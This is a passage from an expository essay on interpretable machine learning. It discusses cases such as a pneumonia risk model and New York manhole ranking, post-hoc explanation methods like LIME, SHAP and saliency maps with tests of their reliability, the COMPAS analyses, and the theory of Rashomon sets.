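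Held-out accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 of these patients, of whom 50 died, and that 200 would have died if sent home. A model that gives each patient a 5% risk predicts the 50 recorded deaths. A corrected model that gives each a 20% risk predicts 200, so it appears much less accurate, although the hospital needs its estimates to decide whom to admit. More test cases would not help, nor would cases from another hospital that treated asthma the same way. As in the radiotherapy example, the labels record what happened under the old treatment policy, which the hospital wants to change.

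Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and anyone could see this in its graph.

An expert can edit such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its graph. If the expert deletes the asthma term, asthma no longer affects the prediction. Redrawing the graph can instead make asthma raise the predicted risk. Neither edit changes the other terms. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average risk score.

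Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining would be a different repair, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs and their terms could change to capture part of the same pattern. If an expert redraws the graph, the new height has to come from medical knowledge rather than the data, because patients with asthma had usually received intensive care.

The additive model also revealed patterns that the 1990s team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, explains that the earlier team did not know about the chest pain pattern because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it. But that team also had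 a logistic regression with readable weights, and if it gave chest pain a negative weight, the team had evidence of the pattern and did not act on it.

### Manholes in New York

Rudin began working on interpretable models after a project to prevent fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Columbia University and the power company Con Edison started working together in 2004. They used old records to rank manholes by risk so that the company could decide which to inspect and repair first. The records were messy and included dispatchers' shorthand notes and cable data going back to the nineteenth century.

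In an interview with the website AIhub, Rudin calls the first attempt, which used a black box, "a disaster" because it recommended repairs that made no sense. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on one of Rudin's talks, describes the project's black boxes as highly accurate. If so, the problem did not show up in their accuracy scores.

The team then switched to simple models, which Con Edison's engineers could read. In *Rage Against the Machine Learning*, an episode of the podcast Stats + Stories, Rudin recalls showing the company that a model relied on the number of neutral cables in a manhole. Neutral cables are ground cables that normally carry no current.

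*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues) explains why this was a mistake. After a fire or explosion, crews often replaced cables in the manhole and put in more neutral ones. A high share of neutral cables therefore indicated a past event, not necessarily a future one, so the team could not use it for prediction. This is a form of leakage, because the cable records contained information that nobody would have had before the event. A held-out test using the same records would have given the model a higher score for relying on that information.

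The engineers also used a tool described in *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009). It produced a profile of a single manhole, including the reasons for its rank. Studying one manhole had previously taken days. The profiles helped the team remove outliers and misleading inputs.

The power-grid models were mainly simple weighted sums. In a blind test, the team ranked 27,212 manholes in the Bronx without any data from 2009, then checked the ranking against that year's events. Serious events had occurred at 18 manholes, eight of which were in the riskiest 10% of the ranking. A random ranking would have put about two there. Eighteen manholes are too few to estimate the share precisely, but the ranking was clearly better than chance.

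Rudin reports that different algorithms trained on the same fixed data differed in performance by at most 1%, while correcting and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. This supports the view that readable models can improve accuracy by helping people find bad data. But the comparison was not controlled. The team cleaned the records, designed better inputs and consulted engineers during the same project, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from being able to read the models.

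### Limits of reading a model

In both cases, people needed to know the subject to recognise the mistake. Someone without medical training might accept that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a statistician would have no reason to know when crews install neutral cables. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore judges an interpretation partly by whether it gives a particular audience useful insight. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need a different account of the same model.

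The reader must also know what the inputs mean. In the pneumonia data, a blood urea nitrogen value of zero usually meant that nobody had done the test or that staff assumed the result was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem healthy. A reader who took the zero literally would draw a false conclusion about blood chemistry.

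An odd graph sometimes reveals such a problem. When the heart-rate graph looked strange, Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every rate in that range as zero because they considered those rates normal. But if an input is called "component 17", a reader can't compare its effect with what they know, even if the model's formula fits on one line.

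Even with meaningful inputs, a weight does not show what would happen if someone changed the input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on which other inputs a model includes. These invented figures show how:

| | Vaccinated people | Of these, got flu | Unvaccinated people | Of these, got flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
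| Old | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

A model without age as an input would give vaccination a positive weight, because vaccinated people got flu almost twice as often. With age included, the weight would be negative, because vaccinated people got flu less often in both age groups. Both models would describe the data correctly. The asthma term likewise correctly describes how often treated patients died, but it is dangerous if a reader takes it to mean that asthma protects people.

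When inputs are closely related, training can also produce several equally accurate models with different weights, as it did with the genetic variants and eye pressure. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes after small alterations to the data or the model. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. This is a good way to choose a model for prediction, but a weight that disappears in another equally accurate model is weak evidence about what causes the disease.

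## Whether explanations of a black box can be trusted

A hospital or court that already uses a black box may not want to replace it with a readable model. It can instead use a separate method, applied after training, to explain the black box's predictions. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation, and its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such explanations, mainly because their fidelity is never perfect.

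### How the main methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a black box in the neighbourhood of a single case, using a model simple enough to read. This simple model is called a local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work with any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier decides that a post in an internet discussion group is about atheism and not Christianity. LIME explains the decision as follows:

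1. It makes thousands of copies of the post and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original post.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few words to the recorded probabilities.

Let f be the black box, g the surrogate, and π(z) the closeness of copy z to the original. LIME looks for the g that minimises

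Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all copies and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty simply rules out any g that uses more than a chosen number of words. This objective resembles the one for rule lists, except that LIME fits g to the black box's outputs instead of the true labels.

Suppose the classifier gives "atheism" a probability of 90% for the full post, 30% without the word "Posting", 85% without "God" and 25% without either. The surrogate's estimate is then 25%, plus 60 points if "Posting" is present and 5 points if "God" is present. A reader can see that the classifier relies mainly on a word from the post's header.

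LIME has limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", hiding patches of the image won't reveal this, because the tint is in every patch. If the black box's output changes in a complicated way even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it well. The random choice of copies also affects the result. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty it causes.

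Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different approach, called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players. SHAP divides the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known, and let n be the number of inputs. The contribution of input i is

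φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that input i makes.

For example, suppose a sepsis model has two inputs and its average predicted risk is 20%. The average is 30% for patients with a fever and 40% for patients with a fast heart rate. The model predicts 80% for a patient with both.

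| Order | Fever adds | Fast heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 10 points | 50 points |
| Heart rate first | 40 points | 20 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 25 points | 35 points |

The two contributions add up to 60 points, the difference between 20% and 80%. Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations that add up contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three.

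With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to consider, so the software usually considers only a sample of them. It also often treats the inputs as unrelated, which can produce impossible cases. COMPAS, for example, uses both a person's current age and their age at first arrest. Software that varied these independently could run the model on a 22-year-old who was first arrested at 40, and the output would affect the explanation of a real person's score.

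*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a saliency map that shows which pixels most influence the score a network gives to one category, such as "pneumonia". The map is based on the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change as the pixel got brighter. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. A colour pixel has three, and the map shows the largest, ignoring minus signs. If the derivatives are 0.5 for red, −2 for green and 1 for blue, the map shows 2. The map therefore doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the pneumonia score.

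### Matching outputs and matching reasons

Rudin argues that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simple explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the black box either.

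However, people can often tell where an explanation's outputs differ from the black box's. Suppose a lender explains its black box with a short rule list, and the two agree on 900 of 1,000 loan applications. The lender can run both on every application, so it knows which 100 have no valid explanation. If all 100 come from the 200 self-employed applicants, the two agree on 50% of applications from the self-employed and 100% of the rest. The lender could keep using the rule list for the other applicants and find another way to explain its decisions to the self-employed.

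The more serious problem is that two models can give the same output for different reasons. The disease rule and the scanner rule described earlier agree on 82% of patients in the development hospital, but one uses a sign of illness and the other uses a mark left by a machine. If someone used the scanner rule to explain the disease rule, the explanation would be wrong even for the patients on whom the two rules agree.

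Rudin's main example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression predicts whether COMPAS rated a person's risk as medium or high instead of low, using race, age, sex, criminal history and whether the person went on to reoffend. Being Black has a weight of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.6. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no previous offences who faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend, the predicted chance of a higher rating is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black, a relative increase of 45%.

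This doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average than white defendants, and COMPAS gives younger people higher scores. A regression that accounts for age imprecisely can attribute part of the effect of age to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, think this is what happened. They criticise ProPublica for assuming that the effect of age is linear. ProPublica's published table in fact uses three age bands, which are also imprecise. In Rudin, Wang and Coker's partial reconstruction of COMPAS, the age-dependent part of the raw score falls by about 0.8 between 25 and 45, a range that ProPublica's regression treats as a single band.

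Rudin, Wang and Coker then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score and trained models to predict the remainder. A linear model had a typical error of 0.562 with race as an input and 0.572 without it. The differences for three other kinds of model were about as small. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion has a weakness similar to ProPublica's. A model that doesn't use race can imitate COMPAS almost as well as one that does, but this doesn't show which inputs COMPAS uses. None of the imitations was very accurate, and the team had no data on 22 questionnaire items about work, education and substance abuse. The paper acknowledges that only COMPAS's designers could verify its hypotheses.

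ProPublica also found that, among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high rating. This finding comes from counting COMPAS's actual ratings, not from imitating its formula, so it is correct whatever the formula is, but it doesn't explain why the rates differ.

Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's regression "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Either term would fit the regression, which ProPublica presented as a test for racial disparities, not as an explanation of the formula.

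Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is too broad. It works against a simple copy of a whole model, but not against a limited claim that people can check, because a partial account can be true. In the LIME example, deleting "Posting" lowers the classifier's probability for "atheism" from 90% to 30%. This leaves out most of what the classifier does, but it is exactly true, and anyone can check it by running the classifier.

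### Missing information and long forms

Rudin also objects that explanations can leave out too much to be useful. In one of her examples, saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent who says a house's price depends on its roof and back garden without saying how. Researchers often publish maps only for the correct label, so readers may not notice that the map for a wrong label looks the same.

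LIME and SHAP give more detail because their contributions have a size and a sign, but they can also leave out important facts. In the sepsis example, fever and a fast heart rate raise the risk by 10 and 20 points separately but by 60 points together. Their Shapley values are 25 and 35, the same as in a model where fever always added 25 points and a fast heart rate always added 35.

Rudin also argues that it is difficult for a judge to combine a score with information that isn't in the database when the judge can't see how the score works. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, for example, so a judge has to allow for it separately. Or suppose a judge learns that a defendant has just lost a job. The judge can't tell how far COMPAS has already counted this through its questions about work, and might count it twice. With the five-item score card described earlier, the judge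 could see that employment isn't one of the items, but would still have to decide how much the job loss matters. Publishing the list of COMPAS's inputs would prevent some of these mistakes, even if the formula remained secret.

Rudin makes a similar objection to counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would reverse a decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they owed $1,000 less. But the smallest change may differ between applicants, and the bank may not know which changes are easy for a particular applicant.

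Rudin warns that complicated models give people many chances to make mistakes. The earlier estimate that about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain an error assumes that people get 1% of the entries wrong and that the errors are independent.

Suppose instead that clerks rush one form in ten and get 10% of the entries on those forms wrong, but fill in the other forms perfectly. The overall error rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of forms contain an error. Many errors would also have little effect on the score.

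Rudin, Wang and Coker describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed an incorrect entry only after the denial, and could not get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the entry had affected his score. Simple models are also vulnerable to data-entry errors. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant was released and murdered a bystander before the trial.

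This objection applies to long forms and secret formulas more than to explanations. An accurate explanation might help people find errors. If it attributed a high score to 12 previous arrests, a defendant with only two would know something was wrong. An inaccurate explanation would make errors harder to find, because developers would have to work out whether the black box or the explanation was at fault.

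### Tests of saliency maps

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what the black box computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore asked the simpler question of whether a saliency map depends at all on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

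Maps based on plain gradients (the derivatives described above) passed, and so did GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the network's numbers were random.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. After the team randomised the network, the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the originals, but a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph. Someone judging by eye might have thought the map was still a good explanation.

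Some of the saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that people naturally notice edges, so these maps can look convincing whether or not they reflect the network. It cites one experiment in which saliency maps didn't help people predict a network's answers, and another in which they helped only a little.

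Passing these tests doesn't prove that a map is correct, because a map could depend on every parameter in a network and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a newer kind of image classifier and found that the maps changed considerably. The paper treats this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions.

Failing the tests may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. In its modified test, each image contained more than one object, but only one determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted that object and passed.

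### Tests with hidden shortcuts

A more direct test is to build a shortcut into a model and see whether an explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The hand model estimated the age group of the bones. For one version, the team added a hospital tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background as the shortcut.

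The team counted a model as flawed if adding the shortcut to images from other groups changed more than 85% of its predictions to the linked group, and as sound if it changed less than 10%. The table shows how similar the maps were for the hand X-rays with the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The team treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
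|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's map of a tagged image, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound models' maps of an untagged image, compared with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several slightly altered copies of an image. All four methods highlighted the tag for the flawed model, which relied on it, but also for the sound model, which ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it.

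The last row represents a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. The figures support this most clearly for Guided BackProp, whose maps were very similar for the sound and flawed models. The other methods' maps differed more, but a developer usually has no sound model for comparison and might see nothing strange in the flawed model's map. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the blur was in the image.

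The team also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
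|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered people's rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, but they did not clearly reject it. With a warning, only those who used TCAV clearly rejected it. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output, so it can find a shortcut only if someone thinks to test for it. Showing people the training images that most influenced a prediction lowered their rating of the sound model as well, which suggests that it made them more cautious in general.

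*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. All these experiments concern accidental errors, but people can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

### Different models with the same explanation

Some of these failures follow from the mathematics of the methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between a prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on that input's effect.

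The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose two models predict whether people will fail to repay a loan, using only their existing debt. Both predict a 10% risk for someone with no debt, the baseline, and a 30% risk for an applicant who owes $10,000. A complete explanation method must attribute 20 percentage points of that applicant's risk to debt in both models.

| Existing debt | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
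|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | 10% |
| $9,000 | 28% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Contribution of debt at $10,000 | +20 points | +20 points |

If the applicant pays off $1,000, the risk falls in model A but rises in model B. The explanation is the same in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to decide what to do.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a user has only the contributions from a complete and linear method, no way of reading them is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how changing an input would affect the output. Someone who guesses "the input matters" at random 70% of the time will be right about 70% of the models where it matters and 30% of those where it doesn't. These figures total 100%, and no rule based only on the contributions can guarantee a higher total.

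The proof holds only for classes of models flexible enough to contain many different shapes, which include most neural networks. It also requires a baseline that includes values some distance from the case. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the contributions do reveal how the model behaves.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often explanations mislead people in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They point to a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that isn't valid in general.

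They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In the loan example, one more run with a debt of $9,000 would be enough. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same by swapping the markers on X-rays. This method takes more work when there are many inputs to change, but it tests the model's behaviour directly.

### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

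Despite these problems, explanations have helped people find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on the discussion-group posts about atheism and Christianity, and it classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The team then removed many such features by hand and trained a second classifier, which scored 88.6%.

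The team collected 819 web pages on each subject to see which classifier was better outside the discussion groups. The first classifier got 57.3% of them right and the second got 69.0%. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have chosen the first. People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, were good at choosing the better classifier after comparing explanations for a few posts.

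In another experiment, people used LIME to remove words that seemed irrelevant from the worse classifier. After three rounds, which took less than 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which these people had never seen. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal problems that held-out accuracy misses. But the shortcuts were ordinary words that plainly had nothing to do with religion. A blurred background or a slight difference in contrast would be much harder to recognise as a shortcut.

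Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and none of the huskies did. The team showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before they saw explanations, ten of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so it doesn't show whether explanations would also have made the students distrust one.

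Even Rudin accepts that explanations can expose shortcuts. She writes that the problem in Zech and colleagues' X-ray study would have been noticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model". The saliency maps in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study likewise highlighted markers, and later experiments confirmed that these affected the predictions.

An approximate explanation can justify a belief if people know roughly how large its errors are. A thermometer accurate to within half a degree can show that someone with a reading of 40°C has a fever, but it cannot distinguish 37.2°C from 37.4°C. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to measure LIME's errors by applying it to readable classifiers that used no more than ten words for any case. LIME found over 90% of the words they used. This check cannot be done on a large neural network, because nobody has a list of the features it uses.

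How much harm a wrong explanation does depends on how people use it. A developer who sees a highlighted hospital tag can remove it from the image and run the model again, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. A defendant who receives the wrong reason for a COMPAS score can't test it this way, and might use an appeal to dispute a factor that had no effect on the score.

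## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

A court or lender that distrusts explanations of a black box could use an interpretable model instead. The usual objection is that an interpretable model would make more mistakes. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented the random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), wrote in 2001 that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

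*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) discusses these remarks and a reply from Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. Hoadley had found that his models with 27 to 36 inputs all did equally well on test cases. A single scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac was an exception.

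The belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability persisted. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA published a chart that showed accuracy falling as models became more explainable. Rudin objected in 2019 that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. A chart like this might also compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, which would be little evidence of how accurate a modern interpretable model can be.

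Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and that they often aren't when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, as in a table of ages, debts and previous arrests. On such data, she says, logistic regression and short rule lists often do about as well as neural networks once developers have prepared the data properly. She accepts that the choice of method matters much more for images and sound.

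If every readable model also belongs to a larger class of complicated ones, the best model in the larger class is at least as accurate as the best readable one. But developers have limited data and rarely find the best model in a class, so the readable model they train may still be more accurate than the black box they train. Suppose the best possible black box would be wrong 20% of the time and the best possible readable model 22%. If training produces a black box that is five points worse than the best and a readable model that is only two points worse, the black box will be wrong 25% of the time and the readable model 24%.

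### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for why accurate readable models often exist depends on the Rashomon set. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the training error of model f, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest training error. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}

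If the best model gets 30% of the training cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class with a training error of 31% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

Rudin proposed in 2019, as a theory that might hold, that if many different models are nearly as accurate as the best, at least one of them is probably interpretable. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves some versions of this under specific conditions.

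In the easiest version, the simple models are a random sample of the complicated ones. If a share r of the class is in the Rashomon set and the sample contains m models, the chance that at least one of them is in the set is about

1 − (1 − r)^m

With r at 1%, a random sample of 459 models has a 99% chance of including at least one accurate model. Semenova and colleagues use random sampling to represent simple models that are spread fairly evenly among the complicated ones, though nobody would choose simple models that way.

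Real Rashomon ratios are far smaller than 1%. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by the same team in which even large Rashomon sets made up only about 10⁻³⁷% of the class. At that ratio, a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ models to be very likely to include one from the Rashomon set. By comparison, there are only about 8 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four with 20 yes-or-no inputs. The argument therefore needs a reason other than chance why simple models should be close to good ones.

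A second theorem provides one, under three conditions. Every good complicated model must have a simple model whose outputs differ from its own by at most a small distance δ. The measure of error must be smooth, so that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its error. And the Rashomon set must be large enough to leave some room around the good models. The set then contains at least as many simple models as there are good complicated models that are all more than 2δ apart from one another.

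Whether simple models come close enough depends on the number of inputs. If risk depends only on age, a function with ten levels can always match a curve between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. With d inputs, a model might divide the cases into a fixed grid and give each cell one risk. Halving the error can then take 2^d times as many cells. For ten inputs that is 1,024 times as many, too many for anyone to read. Many real relationships are much simpler than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show which ones.

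The smoothness condition also excludes accuracy as a measure, because a rise in a model's estimated risk from 49.9% to 50.1% flips its yes-or-no prediction and can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The theorem suits measures such as the squared error of a predicted probability. Semenova and colleagues consider their conditions plausible but say that most are hard to verify in practice. They suggest an indirect check, which is to compare several very different methods on the same data. If the methods do about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a readable model.

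### Why noise might help simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why large Rashomon sets are common. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the labels. Two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently after release because one finds a job and the other doesn't, and no model can tell them apart from age and record alone.

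A short calculation shows how noise brings models closer together. Suppose a model has error rate e, and each label then flips with probability ρ, independently of everything else. Its new error rate is

e′ = e + ρ(1 − 2e)

If two models have error rates of 10% and 15% and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, their error rates become 26% and 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three because flipping a fraction ρ of the labels multiplies every gap by 1 − 2ρ. If the Rashomon set includes every model within four points of the best, the noise brings the second model into the set.

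The 2023 paper takes a longer route, in which noise leads developers to choose simpler models. The steps have different kinds of support.

| Step | What the theory proves | What else supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's errors more variable | Proved for several kinds of noise | – |
| More variable errors mean worse results on new cases | Only that the guaranteed limit on the drop gets looser | The drop grew with noise in tests on four datasets |
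| Developers respond by choosing a simpler class | Nothing, since this concerns what people do | Cross-validation chose shallower trees as noise increased |
| A larger share of the simpler class is close to its best model | Proved for decision trees under two conditions | Tests on 19 datasets |
| Some readable model is about as accurate as the best black box | Only under the conditions of the 2019 theorems | Comparisons on particular datasets |

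Cross-validation, in the third row, means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The researchers also proved more directly that adding noise to the inputs increases the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. When they added noise to the labels of 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

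The fourth step doesn't show that simple models are accurate, because it compares them only with the best simple model. A class whose only member always predicts "no arrest" has a Rashomon ratio of 100%, but that model is useless. The evidence that a simpler class is accurate has to come from the third step, where developers test it on held-out cases. A simpler class is also not necessarily readable. In one of the paper's experiments, noise reduced the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble, which is a black box that adds up many small trees.

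Noise also narrows a gap in accuracy without closing it. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, and all four combinations are equally common. An additive model with a separate term for each variant can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, for an accuracy of at most 75%, while a tree that splits on both variants gets 100%. If 30% of the labels flip, these figures become 60% and 70%. The gap falls from 25 points to ten, which could still matter a great deal to patients.

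In this example the better model is also readable. That fits Rudin's reply that Breiman compared black boxes only with linear models and poorly optimised trees. For her, simple models include any that fit on a sheet of paper, such as an additive model with curves or a carefully optimised tree. But if the disease depended on ten variants in this way, an accurate tree would need more than a thousand end points.

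Developers can now check whether good small trees exist. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced SORTD, which lists every near-best tree in order, starting with the best, so users can stop whenever they have enough. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, is approximate but much faster. It gives each tree a budget that covers its training errors and a penalty for each end point. For each possible question, it quickly builds reasonably good subtrees and drops the question if these exceed the budget.

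On each of 22 datasets where an exact list was available for comparison, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the near-best trees on average. For a dataset of 5,000 customers with 472 yes-or-no inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took more than 34 hours. A developer can therefore hardly argue any more that looking for a good small tree would take too long. But these trees are near-best only among small trees, so a developer still has to compare them with a black box on held-out cases.

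A long list of good models also brings back the problem of underspecification. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, so one might refuse a loan that another would approve.

### Courts and credit

The best-known comparison is between COMPAS and the three-rule list that CORELS produced. Rudin reports that the two were about equally accurate both for people who were arrested again and for people who were not.

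This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS is probably a black box due to secrecy rather than complexity. CORELS may also have had an advantage in Broward County because it learned from the county's own records. Rudin cites more direct evidence from other research, which found readable models about as accurate as standard machine-learning methods for several types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

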